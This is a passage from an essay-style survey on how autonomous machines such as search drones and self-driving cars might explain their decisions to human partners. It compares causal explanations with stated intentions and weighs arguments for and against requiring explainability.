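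Researchers tested this method on a machine that played a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with four actions and nine variables. In one example, the machine built a supply depot and was asked why it had not built barracks. It had one depot, and the model calculated that it would have built barracks if it had had three. The machine's explanation was that it built the depot to have more depots, with the eventual goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings.

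This is a causal explanation, but it describes what the action was for. A drone using the same method would probably answer that it turned back to have more charge, so that it could search more sectors later. That answer is more like a statement of intention than like "The headwind". Readers can easily tell the two styles of message apart, but one causal model can produce either.

The graph also describes how actions change the game, rather than how the policy chooses between them. The model could be right about what depots are good for while the policy built one for some other reason. Madumal and colleagues partly addressed this by checking whether their models could predict the machine's next action. With linear regression, the StarCraft model predicted correctly 94.7 per cent of the time. Their model of a simulated walking robot was correct only about 57 per cent of the time, because the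 robot's movements vary continuously and the method is designed for separate actions. Good predictions are some evidence that the model has captured how the policy chooses, but two systems can make the same choices for different reasons.

The designer has to supply the graph, which Madumal and colleagues call a weakness of the method. They argue that specifying the direction of causes is still much easier than modelling the whole environment, and that data can show whether the designer was right. The method makes no assumption about what the listener knows, so it would tell a partner about the wind even if they were standing in it.

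A related tool for the same game comes closer to the partner's practical needs by showing what would have changed the AI's action. XAITK's *Counterfactual Explanations for Enhancing Human-Machine Teaming* describes a program that explains an AI commanding a squad of marines, which a human player can also command. Its designers defined readable variables, such as the number of enemies in the top half of the screen, and trained a model on several hundred episodes to predict the AI's actions from them. The program then looks for a change in the variables that would have led to a different action. A typical explanation is that the AI would have moved elsewhere if there had been more than two enemies in the top half. The model matched the AI's actions more than 99 per cent of the time on episodes not used in training. The player receives the explanations only in a review afterwards.

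### Explaining the calculation itself

Some machines do contain a model of the world, and plan by calculating with it. Engineers often write such a problem as a Markov decision process. This consists of the states the machine can be in, the actions it can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each such step. The value of a state is the reward the machine can expect from there on if it always acts as well as possible:

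V(s) = max over actions a of Σ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Here T is the probability of moving from state s to state s′, R is the reward for doing so, and γ is a number below one that makes later rewards count less. The sum covers all the states the action might lead to. The machine solves these equations to get its policy.

In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2023) set out to explain this calculation. Their method answers contrastive questions, which ask why the machine chose one action in a given state rather than another. They turn the parts of the decision process into a causal graph, arrange it in layers so that each layer affects only the next, and remove anything irrelevant to the question. An algorithm then searches for sets of variables that meet a version of Halpern and Pearl's definition of a cause.

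The candidate causes can come from any part of the decision process, so the drone could give several kinds of answer:

| Part of the calculation | What the drone might report |
|---|---|
| Facts about the present state | The charge was at 45 per cent and there was a headwind |
| Rewards | Losing the drone would cost more than leaving a sector unsearched |
| Probabilities | It would probably have run out of power before reaching base |
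| Value of later states | It could search more sectors after recharging |

All four explanations could be true at once, but they suit different questions. A partner who thinks the drone is too cautious would learn most from the one about rewards. Nashed and colleagues point out that earlier methods were mostly limited to one kind of explanation. According to their comparison, Madumal's method can cite facts about the state and rewards, but not probabilities or the value of later states.

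The analysis of present facts holds the policy fixed, so it can show which facts made the drone turn back, but not what its policy would have been if it had weighed things differently. In a longer version of the same work, Nashed, Goldman and colleagues (2022) address this with a separate causal model that reproduces the calculation of the policy. They proved that, for tasks that end within a fixed number of steps, the model's graph exactly preserves the causes of the decision. For other tasks, they offer approximations.

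This method comes closer than Madumal's to explaining what produced the decision, because it builds the graph from the machine's own calculation, so nobody has to draw it. A person still has to write the decision process, with meaningful state variables, probabilities and rewards, and decide which of these to consider as possible causes. If the machine's policy is in a large neural network, there is no such list of parts to work from. Participants in the study saw the explanations in a fixed sentence pattern, "The car did this because of that".

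The graph's size is a problem even where the parts exist. Its last layer needs one variable for every combination of state and action. If the drone tracked 100 levels of charge, two kinds of wind, four sectors and two actions, that layer alone would have 1,600 variables. Researchers are still developing causal models of such processes, and *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026) is a recent example.

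### Replaying the past

Traffic is harder to draw as a graph than a single drone's flight because each driver reacts to the others and the set of vehicles that matter changes from moment to moment. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that a structural causal model of such a scene could grow too large to compute, would be hard for passengers to follow and would need constant rebuilding. Instead of a fixed graph, their method, CEMA, needs a simulator that can play the scene forward from a given moment in many plausible ways.

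Suppose a self-driving car changes lanes and a passenger asks why. CEMA rolls the scene back to a moment before the lane change, then simulates what happens next 100 times. Other drivers brake, turn or carry on in different simulations, and the car's planner determines how it responds each time. The car changes lanes in some simulations but not in others.

CEMA then compares the worlds in two ways. To find the purpose of the lane change, it subtracts the average rewards in the worlds without a lane change from those in the worlds with one. In the paper's example, the largest difference was in the time to reach the destination. To find what prompted the lane change, it fits a simple statistical model (logistic regression) that predicts from the other vehicles' behaviour whether the car changes lanes. CEMA treats the behaviours with the greatest weight as the main causes, which in the example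 were that the vehicle ahead was slower than the car and was braking.

The passenger hears that changing lanes will shorten the trip. If she asks why, she hears that the other vehicle will be slower. She can also ask what the car would have done if another vehicle had behaved differently. When she asks about a merge that depended on another car stopping, CEMA can simulate that car going straight on and report that her car would have given way.

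This procedure is close to the drone calculation above, and Gyevnar and colleagues based it on Quillien and Lucas's theory. CEMA gets its frequencies from the simulator, whereas the drone calculation took the frequencies of wind and low battery as given. An engineer could apply the procedure to the drone by replaying the flight with different winds and charges. But the drone turns back in only 5 per cent of cases, so 100 replays would contain about five returns, which is little evidence for ranking causes. She could run more replays or make the rare conditions more frequent. Gyevnar and colleagues did something like the latter when their planner gave a possible manoeuvre almost no chance. They raised its probability enough for it to occur in some simulations.

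We saw that changing the frequencies can change which cause the drone names, so this adjustment might have distorted the results. They tested this by making the simulated drivers increasingly unpredictable, and the ranking of causes changed little. It also held up with far fewer than 100 simulations, and in a scene with 20 vehicles, most of which had no influence on the car. The causes agreed with explanations that experts had written in all four of their driving scenarios, which is encouraging, though four short scenarios are not many.

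Even when CEMA's explanations agree with those of experts, it can mistake a correlation for a cause, because it ranks causes by how well they predict the action across simulations. For example, a driver who is about to turn usually slows down as well. If the car's planner responded only to her speed, her turn would still help to predict the car's lane change, and CEMA might list the turn as a cause. To rule that out, an engineer would have to simulate drivers who turn without slowing and drivers who slow without turning.

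People have to supply more than the simulator. Gyevnar and colleagues chose the features in which CEMA expresses its answers, such as whether a vehicle is braking or is faster than the car. Without a feature for braking, no explanation could mention braking. They also translated each passenger's question into a coded query by hand. To turn the selected causes into sentences, they used a rule-based program rather than a neural network, partly because a neural network might have added things that the analysis had not found.

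### Learning the causes from flight data

All these methods depend on people who already know well how the system works. A program that could learn the causal graph from recorded data, a task called causal discovery, would save much labour. Rawal (2026), in *Causal Learning for Fault and Anomaly Detection in Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tried this with records from a real uncrewed aircraft whose engine failed in flight. Rawal wanted a graph from which operators could learn both that an engine had failed and why.

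He used a standard method, the PC algorithm, which looks for pairs of variables that stop being related once others are held fixed. For example, throttle and altitude may rise and fall together. If that relation disappears among moments with the same airspeed, the algorithm treats neither as a direct cause of the other and removes the link between them. After many such tests, it assigns directions to the remaining links where it can.

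This reasoning rests on strong assumptions. One is that the data include every common cause of the measured variables. If unrecorded gusts of wind both shake the aircraft and strain the engine, the algorithm may link the shaking directly to the engine strain. Another is that no two effects cancel each other out. If more throttle raises the altitude by one route and lowers it equally by another, throttle and altitude will look unrelated. The statistical test Rawal chose also works properly only if the relations are roughly linear and the variables roughly follow a bell curve.

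Even when all of this holds, the data may fit several graphs. For example, throttle and altitude may be related overall but unrelated at any given airspeed. Throttle may affect airspeed, which affects altitude. Alternatively, altitude may affect airspeed, which affects throttle because an autopilot is adjusting it, or airspeed may affect both of the others. All three graphs predict the same pattern, so more data of the same kind would not distinguish them. The difference matters to someone who wants the aircraft to climb, because changing the throttle would affect altitude only in the first graph.

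Some patterns in the data reveal the direction of causation. In the drone's records, wind and battery are unrelated overall. But among the flights on which the drone carried on, none with a low battery had a headwind, while a tenth of those with a fuller battery did. If two unrelated factors become related when a third is held fixed, both usually affect the third, so the algorithm could tell that wind and battery affect the decision and not the other way round. Where no such pattern exists, somebody has to use prior knowledge or intervene, for instance by moving the throttle and watching the airspeed.

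Rawal used prior knowledge to remove links that broke known physical laws and to keep directions that made sense in terms of flight. He also had to calculate some variables that the aircraft had not recorded. For example, he calculated thrust as half the throttle setting plus half the commanded airspeed, and lift from the measured airspeed and the angle of the nose. One of the main paths in his graph runs from throttle to thrust to airspeed to lift to altitude to engine failure. The links from throttle to thrust and from airspeed to lift would probably have appeared whatever the aircraft had done, because he had calculated thrust partly from throttle and lift partly from airspeed.

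The last arrow in that path, from altitude to engine failure, is more troubling. Rawal describes the event as a controlled engine failure, which suggests that the experimenters shut the engine down on purpose. If so, loss of altitude cannot have caused the failure, and the arrow should run the other way, because an aircraft loses altitude without its engine. Rawal had labelled every moment after the failure as "failed", and a program comparing those moments with earlier ones will find that altitude and failure are related, but not which came first. A drone using this graph could tell its partner that its engine had failed because it was flying too low. She might then order the next drone to fly higher, which would not prevent another engine failure.

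Rawal acknowledges most of these limits. He calls the graph a plausible explanation rather than the definitive truth, and notes that it comes from one failure on one type of aircraft. It is a proof of concept, and better data would remove some of its faults. Records of many failures with known causes would help most, because researchers could use them to check the direction of the arrows before a machine used the graph to explain anything.

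### Agents built on language models

A drone directed by a language model may receive its instructions, sensor readings and mission history as text, and produce its decision as text too. Such a system has no short list of state variables or rewards for Nashed's method to analyse, and no obvious graph for a designer to draw. Asking the model for its reasons may not help. Gyevnar and colleagues considered comparing CEMA with ChatGPT, but dropped the idea because ChatGPT's explanations were inconsistent and only sometimes correct. Later models may well do better, but an engineer would still have to check their answers.

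Replaying the past seems the most promising of these approaches for such agents, since it requires only the ability to run the agent again. An engineer could restore the text the drone had before it turned back, change the headwind to still air and let it decide again. Language models often give different answers to the same input, so she would have to run both versions many times. If the drone turned back in 18 of 20 runs with the headwind and in 3 of 20 without it, she would have good evidence that the wind reading affected the decision.

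She would have to edit the text carefully. If she changed the wind reading to "still" but left in a forecast of strong winds further down, she would be testing how the model handles a contradiction. Twenty runs for each possible cause could also take too long for a partner who is waiting with a ground team. The drone could send a provisional reason at once and check it by replay afterwards, as long as its partner knew whether the reason she was reading had been checked.

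## The case for stating intentions and reasons instead

During a search, a human partner can plan around "I will recharge and then search sector 4" more easily than around "There was a headwind". Some researchers conclude that a machine teammate should tell its partner what it is trying to do. On this view, causal explanations are mainly useful to the public, investigators and engineers, who have to judge or repair the system rather than act alongside it.

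### Why an operator might need something different

Le Guillou and colleagues object that the research linking causal explanations to public trust helps with designing systems that make recommendations, but does not cover machines that act within a team. An operator working with such a machine has to fit her movements around whatever it does next, whereas someone who receives a recommendation can think it over and turn it down.

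Le Guillou and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the message to an operator short. More capable AI techniques tend to be harder to explain, so a full account may not be available. People in a hurry, such as rescuers working with robots after an earthquake, also need rules of thumb about how their partner behaves. The researchers therefore looked for the least information that would let an operator form such rules. They turned to intentions because research on people acting together has found that people coordinate better when they can predict their partner's intentions.

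Stating intentions can also be more practical. It is hard to extract a statement like "I moved right because feature A appeared together with feature B" from a deep learning system. But engineers can build a learning system in layers, with an upper layer that sets goals for a lower one, and display the current goal. Without such a layer, somebody would have to infer the intention from the machine's behaviour, and could get it wrong as easily as a cause.

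The view that intentions suit operators better, while causes suit investigators and engineers, is still a hypothesis. In their experiment, Le Guillou and colleagues compared a machine that displayed its intentions with one that displayed nothing, so they could not tell whether operators would have done better with causes. They don't claim that causes are useless to operators, and they don't discuss investigators or engineers. The Tempe crash supports the part about investigators and engineers, since the people who used its causes had months to study them.

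### Plans that fit together

Two strangers on a crowded pavement adjust to each other so as not to collide, but they aren't yet walking together, as the philosopher Michael Bratman points out in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*. What they lack is a shared intention. In an earlier paper, *Shared Intention* (1993), Bratman proposed that two people share an intention to do something if three conditions hold:

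1. Each intends that they do it.
2. Each intends that they do it because of both their intentions, and by way of plans that mesh.
3. All of this is common knowledge between them.

Two partners' plans mesh when the partners can carry out both of them. Suppose the human partner plans to send her ground team into sector 4 right behind the drone, but the drone plans to recharge first. Both plans are meant to get the whole hillside searched, but they do not mesh. If the drone states its plan, she can see the conflict and fix it, for instance by sending the team in alone. If it mentions only the headwind, she has to guess what it will do next. Bratman also thinks that a shared intention gives people a framework for bargaining. Once she knows that the drone is flying back to recharge, she might offer it a spare battery at a nearer landing pad.

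Bratman's conditions are demanding, and the drone probably doesn't meet them. Its software may contain a list of sectors and a rule about charge, but nothing about her plan or about the two of them searching together. She therefore has to make the plans mesh by herself. That makes it more important for her to know the drone's plan, but it also suggests that a team needs more than stated intentions. A drone that received her plan could warn her of the clash before it turned back.

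### Distal, proximal and motor intentions

"Intention" can refer to both a plan for the afternoon and the start of a single movement. In *The phenomenology of action*, the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie (2008) distinguishes three levels of intention. A distal intention sets a goal and a rough plan, sometimes long before the action. A proximal intention fits the plan to the situation the agent perceives and starts the action. A motor intention sets the details of the movement, such as the grip needed to pick up a cup.

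| Level | What it would be in the drone | What the partner could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Distal | Search all four sectors today and bring the aircraft home | Plan the rest of the search |
| Proximal | Fly to base now, by the valley route | Clear the landing pad |
| Motor | Speed up two rotors to hold course in a gust | Very little, unless she is standing close by |

The higher levels of intention keep working after the lower ones begin. While a person acts, her distal intention keeps the action in line with her wider aims and checks for unwanted side effects. Her proximal intention does the same for the immediate goal, and her motor intention makes rapid corrections that she may not notice. Pacherie describes an experiment in which people pointed at a target and were told to stop if it changed colour. When it changed colour and moved at the same time, people sometimes swerved towards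 its new position instead of stopping. She takes this as evidence that proximal intentions don't fully control motor intentions.

If people can't fully monitor their own motor intentions, they can't report them to a teammate either, but their movements reveal these intentions. A drone could similarly turn towards its landing spot before it descends, which would help a person on the ground more than a message that is out of date before they read it. Words suit the other two levels of intention. Le Guillou and colleagues, who borrowed the scheme, expect distal intentions to matter more as tasks become more complex, but they haven't tested this yet.

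### Reasons for actions, causes for accidents

The psychologist Bertram Malle offers a different argument, based on how people explain behaviour. In his account, they first judge whether the behaviour was intentional. They explain unintentional behaviour by citing mere causes, such as the wet floor that made someone slip. For intentional behaviour, they usually cite the agent's reasons, meaning what she wanted and believed. For example, she took the stairs because she wanted exercise and thought the lift was slow. People can also explain where those reasons came from, or what made the action possible.

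On this account, if a gust pushed the drone off course, the drone should name the gust. If it turned back because its software compared two options, it should give the beliefs and goals behind the choice, or whatever serves the same function in the machine. For example, it could say, "I estimated that I could not search sector 4 and keep my reserve."

A drone can cite a headwind as a cause or as a reason. Someone asked why she took an umbrella may say "It's raining", which is short for her belief that it is raining. In the same way, "the headwind" can be short for the drone's estimate of the wind. The difference matters when the estimate is wrong. If the wind sensor is faulty and the air is still, "there was a headwind" is false, but "I measured a headwind" is true and gives the partner a reason to check the sensor.

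De Graaf and Malle argued in 2017 that autonomous systems should follow the human pattern of explanation. According to Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, they reasoned that people assign human-like traits to artificial agents and so will expect explanations in the same terms they use for human behaviour. This is a claim about expectations, and a partner might expect reasons and find them natural but still coordinate no better when given them.

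### How people explain a self-driving car

In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested which explanations people give and which they like. They made 14 animated clips of traffic seen from above, each 5 to 15 seconds long, in which a blue car did something worth explaining. In one, the car slowed for a right turn because a building blocked its view, then stopped for pedestrians.

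First, 54 people each watched seven clips and learned where the car was heading. They wrote answers to four prompts: a description only, the car's purpose, what had influenced the car, and changes to the scene that would have made it act differently. Half of them read that the car was self-driving, and the rest read only that it was a car.

Then 382 other people each watched one clip and rated 13 of the explanations on five-point scales. Leaving out the plain descriptions, the researchers had 986 explanations with about five ratings each. They averaged the ratings for satisfaction, completeness and detail into a quality score. They also asked how well each explanation let the rater judge when to trust the car and when not to.

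| Prompt | Quality, relative to the counterfactual prompt (95% interval) | Trust, relative to the counterfactual prompt (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | +0.09 (0.05 to 0.13) | +0.04 (−0.01 to 0.09) |
| Influences | +0.10 (0.05 to 0.14) | +0.04 (0.01 to 0.08) |

Asking for a purpose produced better explanations than asking for a counterfactual, but not better than asking what had influenced the car. All the differences were small, and the evidence for an effect on trust was weak.

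The stronger finding about purpose was that the more raters thought an explanation was about the car's goals, desires or intentions, the higher they rated its quality and the more it helped them judge when to trust the car. This held whichever prompt the writer had answered, and this perceived focus on purpose predicted the ratings better than any other feature the researchers measured. Explanations also scored higher when they mentioned more causes, other traffic or the road layout.

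Raters judged that 73 per cent of the writers' explanations combined at least two kinds. Even among the plain descriptions, 38 per cent contained phrases of purpose such as "in order to" or "to let".

The low ratings for counterfactuals are harder to interpret. The counterfactual prompt asked for imagined changes to the scene, not for the reason the car acted, so some answers may have scored badly because they did not answer "why?" Gyevnar and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which people preferred counterfactuals, though those studies used much simpler systems, such as a program that judged whether a driver was over the alcohol limit. A counterfactual can also reveal a purpose if it changes the action instead of the circumstances. For example, "If the car had not stopped, it would have hit the pedestrians" shows that the car stopped to avoid hitting them. Similarly, the drone could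 report that if it had gone on, it would have had to use part of its reserve to get home.

Explanations scored about the same whether the writer had been describing a self-driving car or just a car. Gyevnar and colleagues conclude that people have no qualms about describing autonomous cars in terms of beliefs and intentions. However, the questions to the raters always referred to a self-driving car, so this comparison is better evidence of how people write explanations than of whether they want different ones from machines.

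A bigger gap separates this study from a working team. The raters, all from the United States, watched a familiar activity and had no task of their own to coordinate with the car. The people who wrote the explanations inferred the car's reasons from its movements. Gyevnar and colleagues also leave open whether the explanations people liked would help them predict what the car would do.

They do suggest why knowing a purpose might help. Someone who intends to drive home will take another road if the usual one is closed, so knowing her goal lets us predict where she will end up even when circumstances change. If the partner knows that the drone is going back to recharge, she can expect it at base even if fog closes the valley route, which she couldn't infer from knowing only that a headwind turned it back.

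### Judging a decision by beliefs and goals

Later, the partner may ask whether the drone was right to turn back. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (2022), the philosopher John Zerilli argues that an account of the system's beliefs and goals is often enough to answer questions like this. He starts from what we ask of people. When a council bans tall buildings, we want to know what it believed the ban would achieve and what it wanted to protect. We don't ask for scans of the councillors' brains, although a scan would record more of what happened inside them. If a machine takes over an official role that a person used to hold, he argues, we should normally ask for the same kind of explanation.

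He adds that such an account is short enough to understand and lets us predict what the system will do in other cases. In one example, researchers found that an image classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The explanation "I believe that snow indicates a wolf" leaves out nearly everything about how the network computes its answer, but it is enough for us to reject the decision and predict how the network will classify a husky in the snow.

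Zerilli names several cases in which this is not enough:

- The account does not reliably predict what the system does.
- The system is so simple that its output hardly counts as a decision, in which case we should expect a deeper explanation.
- We know what the system "believes" but not what to make of it. A program might link asthma with recovery from pneumonia, for example, when the real reason is that doctors treat asthmatic patients more aggressively.
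- Someone needs to prevent or repair a malfunction, or improve the system.

These exceptions fit the drone well. If the partner learns that the drone estimated that its charge was too low and aimed to protect its reserve, she can judge whether so large a reserve made sense with a life at stake. If the gauge was showing less charge than the battery had, the same explanation would still be true and the decision would look sound. Only someone who examined the gauge would find the fault.

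Zerilli was mainly thinking of people who want to challenge a decision about themselves, such as prisoners seeking parole, rather than teammates. He allows that an explanation without beliefs or goals can serve if it is just as short and predictive. A causal explanation such as "The headwind; without it I would have gone on" could pass that test. He shows that explanations based on beliefs and goals can be enough, but he doesn't show that they are better than causal ones.

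### Reasons as causes

Those who favour causal explanation can draw a reply from the philosophy of action. In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), Donald Davidson argued, against a common view at the time, that explaining an action by the agent's reasons is a kind of causal explanation. A person can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. Davidson held that the reason she acted on is the one that caused her action.

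The same distinction applies to the drone. Suppose it is due for an inspection at base, but its software ignores inspections during a search. "I am returning for my inspection" would name a goal that the drone has and that the flight serves, but the inspection had no effect on the decision to return. If the partner believed the message, she might cancel the inspection and expect the drone to continue searching.

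A stated intention explains a decision only if it helped to produce it, which is a causal condition. The theories behind the case for intentions already include this condition. In Pacherie's model, distal intentions cause proximal ones, which cause motor ones. In Bratman's account, partners intend to act together *because of* each other's intentions. Zerilli says that to know why someone acted, we must know that the factors she cites actually influenced her action, and he suggests checking whether those factors would predict the same outcome if events were replayed.

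Davidson's argument creates a problem for the causal side, though. If goals can be causes, a drone that truthfully says it is returning to recharge has already given a causal explanation, and it meets Pearl's demand for the language of cause and effect without mentioning the wind. The argument establishes how to classify the message without determining what it should include.

A machine can also state both its purpose and what prompted its action, as CEMA does when it explains a self-driving car's lane change. The drone might say, "Returning to recharge; the headwind left too little charge for sector 4. I will search it next." That takes about seven seconds to say at an ordinary pace. If one drone is reporting to one partner who has that long to listen, there is little reason to choose between purpose and cause.

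### Where the two sides still differ

The dispute matters again when the partner is watching four drones and has time for only one clause from each. The best choice then depends partly on what she already knows. A drone should state its goal if she is standing in the wind and can feel why it turned back, but mention the headwind if she already knows that these drones always recharge when they turn back. It also depends on what she will do next. If she is about to launch another drone during the search, she needs to hear about the headwind because it may turn that drone back too.

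This makes timing a better guide than audience for choosing an explanation. An operator who wants to know the drone's next move during a flight may review the flight later, and then she will want to know what to change. Before the flight, she could use a causal account of what makes the drone turn back, so that she understands more when she hears "returning to base." Investigators need to know purposes as well as outside causes. After the Tempe crash, for example, they had to learn what the one-second pause was for.

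Those who favour stating intentions and those who favour stating causes still disagree about what a designer should build first. The first group would start with a reliable display of the machine's current goal and next step, and add causes when they are needed. The second group would start with a model that can compute what made a difference to the decision, and infer the goal from it. The first approach probably takes less work for a machine that plans explicitly. For a machine that doesn't, the designer needs something like the second approach anyway, to check that the displayed goal is the one that drives the behaviour.

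### Machines that may have no beliefs or goals

Some philosophers would say that talk of a drone's intentions is false. *Machine Intentions* sets out Lynne Rudder Baker's argument that an agent must be able to form intentions, that forming them requires an irreducible first-person perspective, and that machines lack one. If she is right, a drone does not intend to recharge, however well its software plans the flight.

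Daniel Dennett argues that we can use words like "belief" and "desire" for a machine without settling what is going on inside it. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour we can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. His favourite example is a chess computer, whose next move is far easier to predict by supposing that it wants to win and knows the rules than by tracing its circuits. Zerilli adopts this approach and describes a machine's "belief" as an analogy, meaning that something in the machine plays the role in its behaviour that a belief plays in ours.

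People seem to have little trouble seeing a robot as both a machine and an agent. Veit and Browning (2023), in *Social robots and the intentional stance*, note that people treat social robots as designed artefacts while willingly interacting with them as if they were real agents. A human partner can say that a drone is "going home to recharge" and still remember that its wind sensor is cheap.

The analogy misleads when it leads people to predict the wrong behavior. Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, observes that people sometimes merely talk as if a robotic vacuum cleaner wants to go to the kitchen, but can also attribute beliefs and desires to a machine and assume that it will act rationally on them. That assumption is riskier than the figure of speech. If a human colleague says she is searching sector 4 for the missing walker, we expect her to stop if she finds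 an injured climber. A drone with the same stated goal might fly past the climber because its software looks only for someone in a red jacket, so a partner who understood its message correctly would still be wrong to expect it to stop.

Talk of intentions can also hide who made a choice. Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argues that AI systems can pursue goals but depend on the human goals and values built into their design, and so cannot be morally responsible for what they do. Gyevnar and colleagues warn that after an accident, a company could draw attention away from the car's designers by describing the car's action as if a person had taken it.

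Careful wording avoids much of this. "Returning to base to recharge" states a purpose without claiming that the drone wants anything, and an engineer can check it against the flight plan. A partner who hears "My operators set a reserve of 20 per cent" knows to call the operators if she thinks the reserve is too large.

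## The case against requiring explanations, and what the rules now ask

People who want a machine teammate to state causes and people who want it to state intentions agree that it should give its partner some explanation. Sceptics accept that explanations can be useful, but deny that designers should have a general duty to provide them. This view has some support in current laws and military policies, which require testing, oversight and clear displays more often than reasons for particular decisions.

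### When a good record is enough

Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong.

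In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used medicine's record to argue that accuracy should take priority over explainability in fields where people know little about the underlying causes. He reasoned that doctors often can't explain why a treatment works, so we shouldn't hold AI to a higher standard. In his view, if a hospital chooses a less accurate system because it is easier to explain, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have unnecessary tests. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) sets out this argument in order to answer it.

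That limit matters for the search drone. Engineers know enough about wind and batteries to explain a decision to turn back, but they know much less about how a neural network picks out a person in a photograph of a hillside. If such a network found 95 of 100 test walkers and a more explainable program found 80, a rescue team would need a very good reason to choose the more explainable one.

The argument also applies only to the task that someone has tested. For instance, the program that linked asthma with recovery from pneumonia was right about asthmatic patients who received aggressive treatment, but a hospital could not infer that these patients would survive if sent home.

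One reply is that tests cover only the conditions that testers foresee. Suppose the drone completes 300 test flights without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of such a run would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the flights are good evidence that the rate is lower. Equally good evidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would require about 30,000 flights without a failure. Even then, the calculation assumes that future flights will resemble the tests. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an expert committee's review of research, warns that people may use AI in situations it wasn't trained for, and that a learning system may change over time.

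Buijsman gives the example of Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full moon for an amber traffic light and slowed cars on the highway. A driver who saw the message "Slowing for an amber light" would have understood what was happening, because she could see that there was no light. She could not have worked this out from a good safety record.

Another reply is that a partner who has to take over from the machine needs more than its success rate. Suppose a drone succeeds on 99 per cent of calm flights and 59 per cent of windy ones, and one flight in ten is windy. Its overall success rate is 95 per cent, which is misleading on a windy day. A sceptic can fix this by reporting a separate rate for each condition. But a partner who takes the controls also needs to know where the drone is, what it has already tried and which instruments she can trust. Most of this is information about the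 drone's state, which a good display can show. The reason for the handover can matter too. For example, if the drone gave up control because its wind sensor had failed, a partner who didn't know this might rely on the same sensor.

Buijsman's main reply is that an accurate system doesn't guarantee accurate decisions, because people may ignore good advice or accept bad advice, as several experiments have found. He also argues that people need reasons in order to challenge a mistaken decision and stop the mistake from recurring. However, he acknowledges that most explanation methods tested so far have done little to improve people's reliance on AI, and that if an opaque system still produces better results once people are using it, its results give no grounds for objecting to it.

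### The stakes of the decision

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision and the harm it could do, not on whether a person or a machine made it. In the paper's example, a parent expects a child to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she suddenly started dancing. A rule requiring explanations from all AI systems would therefore apply to many of them for no good reason.

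One of Robbins's examples is a program that monitors emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. He reports that it identified cardiac arrests with 93 per cent accuracy, compared with 73 per cent for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average. He argues that it would be wrong to withhold the program just because it can't give reasons. In his view it cannot cause harm, since at worst it misses a case that the operator might have missed anyway.

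But Robbins adds in a footnote that operators might come to assume that nobody is having a cardiac arrest unless the program flags one, and so could miss patients they would have recognised without it. Whether a machine is low-risk therefore depends partly on how people respond to it. The European Union's AI Act lists systems that evaluate emergency calls as high-risk, so lawmakers would probably classify this program differently from Robbins.

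Padmanabhan Poti and Stanton (2024), in *Mediating Explainer for Human Autonomy Teaming*, apply a similar test to teams. They see little benefit in explanations when the risks are negligible, or when everyone knows and accepts them. But in mission-critical work, they think people need to hear a machine's intentions during the task to trust it. The drone doesn't need to explain each small correction for a gust, but it should explain why it left a sector unsearched when a walker might be lying there.

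Robbins also argues that an explanation gives a person control over a decision only if she can tell whether the reasons were acceptable. But if we already know which reasons are acceptable, he says, we can write them into an ordinary program and don't need machine learning. When a decision requires an explanation, he would therefore use only programs with explicit rules.

This goes too far, because recognising a bad reason is much easier than listing all the good ones. The drone's partner would know that the colour of the landing pad is no reason to end a search, even though she couldn't write a complete set of rules for searching a hillside. Robbins is right about cases where nobody can judge the reason. If a diagnostic program cited the exact colour of a patient's eyes, doctors would have to do research before they knew whether to accept the diagnosis.

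Robbins objects to causal explanations in particular, because a judge who learns how data passed through a program still can't tell whether the program was right to label a defendant high-risk. She needs to know which considerations counted, such as the defendant's race. But if the program would have given a different label to a defendant of another race, race was a cause of the label. Robbins's objection is a good one against technical descriptions of how a program works, but it doesn't apply to a causal explanation that names the factor that made the difference.

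### Time and attention

A 20-word explanation takes eight seconds to say at an ordinary pace. If four drones each gave one such explanation a minute, their human partner would spend 32 seconds of every minute listening. She could read the messages faster, but she would have to look away from the video.

The National Academies committee distinguishes *display transparency* from *explainability*, two things designers often confuse. Display transparency gives a person a real-time understanding of what the system is doing. For the drone, this might be a map that shows its position, charge, current mode and next destination. Explainability provides information, usually after a decision, about the reasoning or factors behind it, which might be a message about why the drone turned back.

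The committee expects people in fast-moving military operations to make decisions mainly from the live display, with explanations mostly helping them understand the system better next time. When there is time to review an explanation, it can also help with the decision at hand. A commander can ask for the reasons for a recommended plan before approving it, and a crew can go through the machine's decisions after the mission.

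Researchers disagree about how much to rely on live displays. Some think displays matter more when a machine keeps learning, because what people learned about it in training goes out of date. Others think people under pressure are too busy to evaluate the machine at all, so they must learn about it in training and briefings beforehand and in reviews afterwards. Neither group would want a long explanation during the action.

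This is a strong argument against long or badly timed explanations, but a weaker one against brief ones. A wind symbol beside the drone's return path could show the cause at a glance. The National Academies committee also cites experiments in which people performed better when a display included the system's reasoning, and several studies found no increase in reported workload. A display can show either causes or intentions, so the distinction between displays and explanations doesn't settle which of them a machine should show.

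In *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Kong, Xing and colleagues (2024) contrast "soft protection", in which a machine warns a person who can still override it, with "hard protection", in which the machine takes control to prevent a dangerous action. Hard protection can work when a warning would come too late, but it may startle an operator who doesn't know the system and lead her to respond badly. She would be better prepared if someone had explained, before the mission, when the machine would take control.

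### Weaker systems and stories told for show

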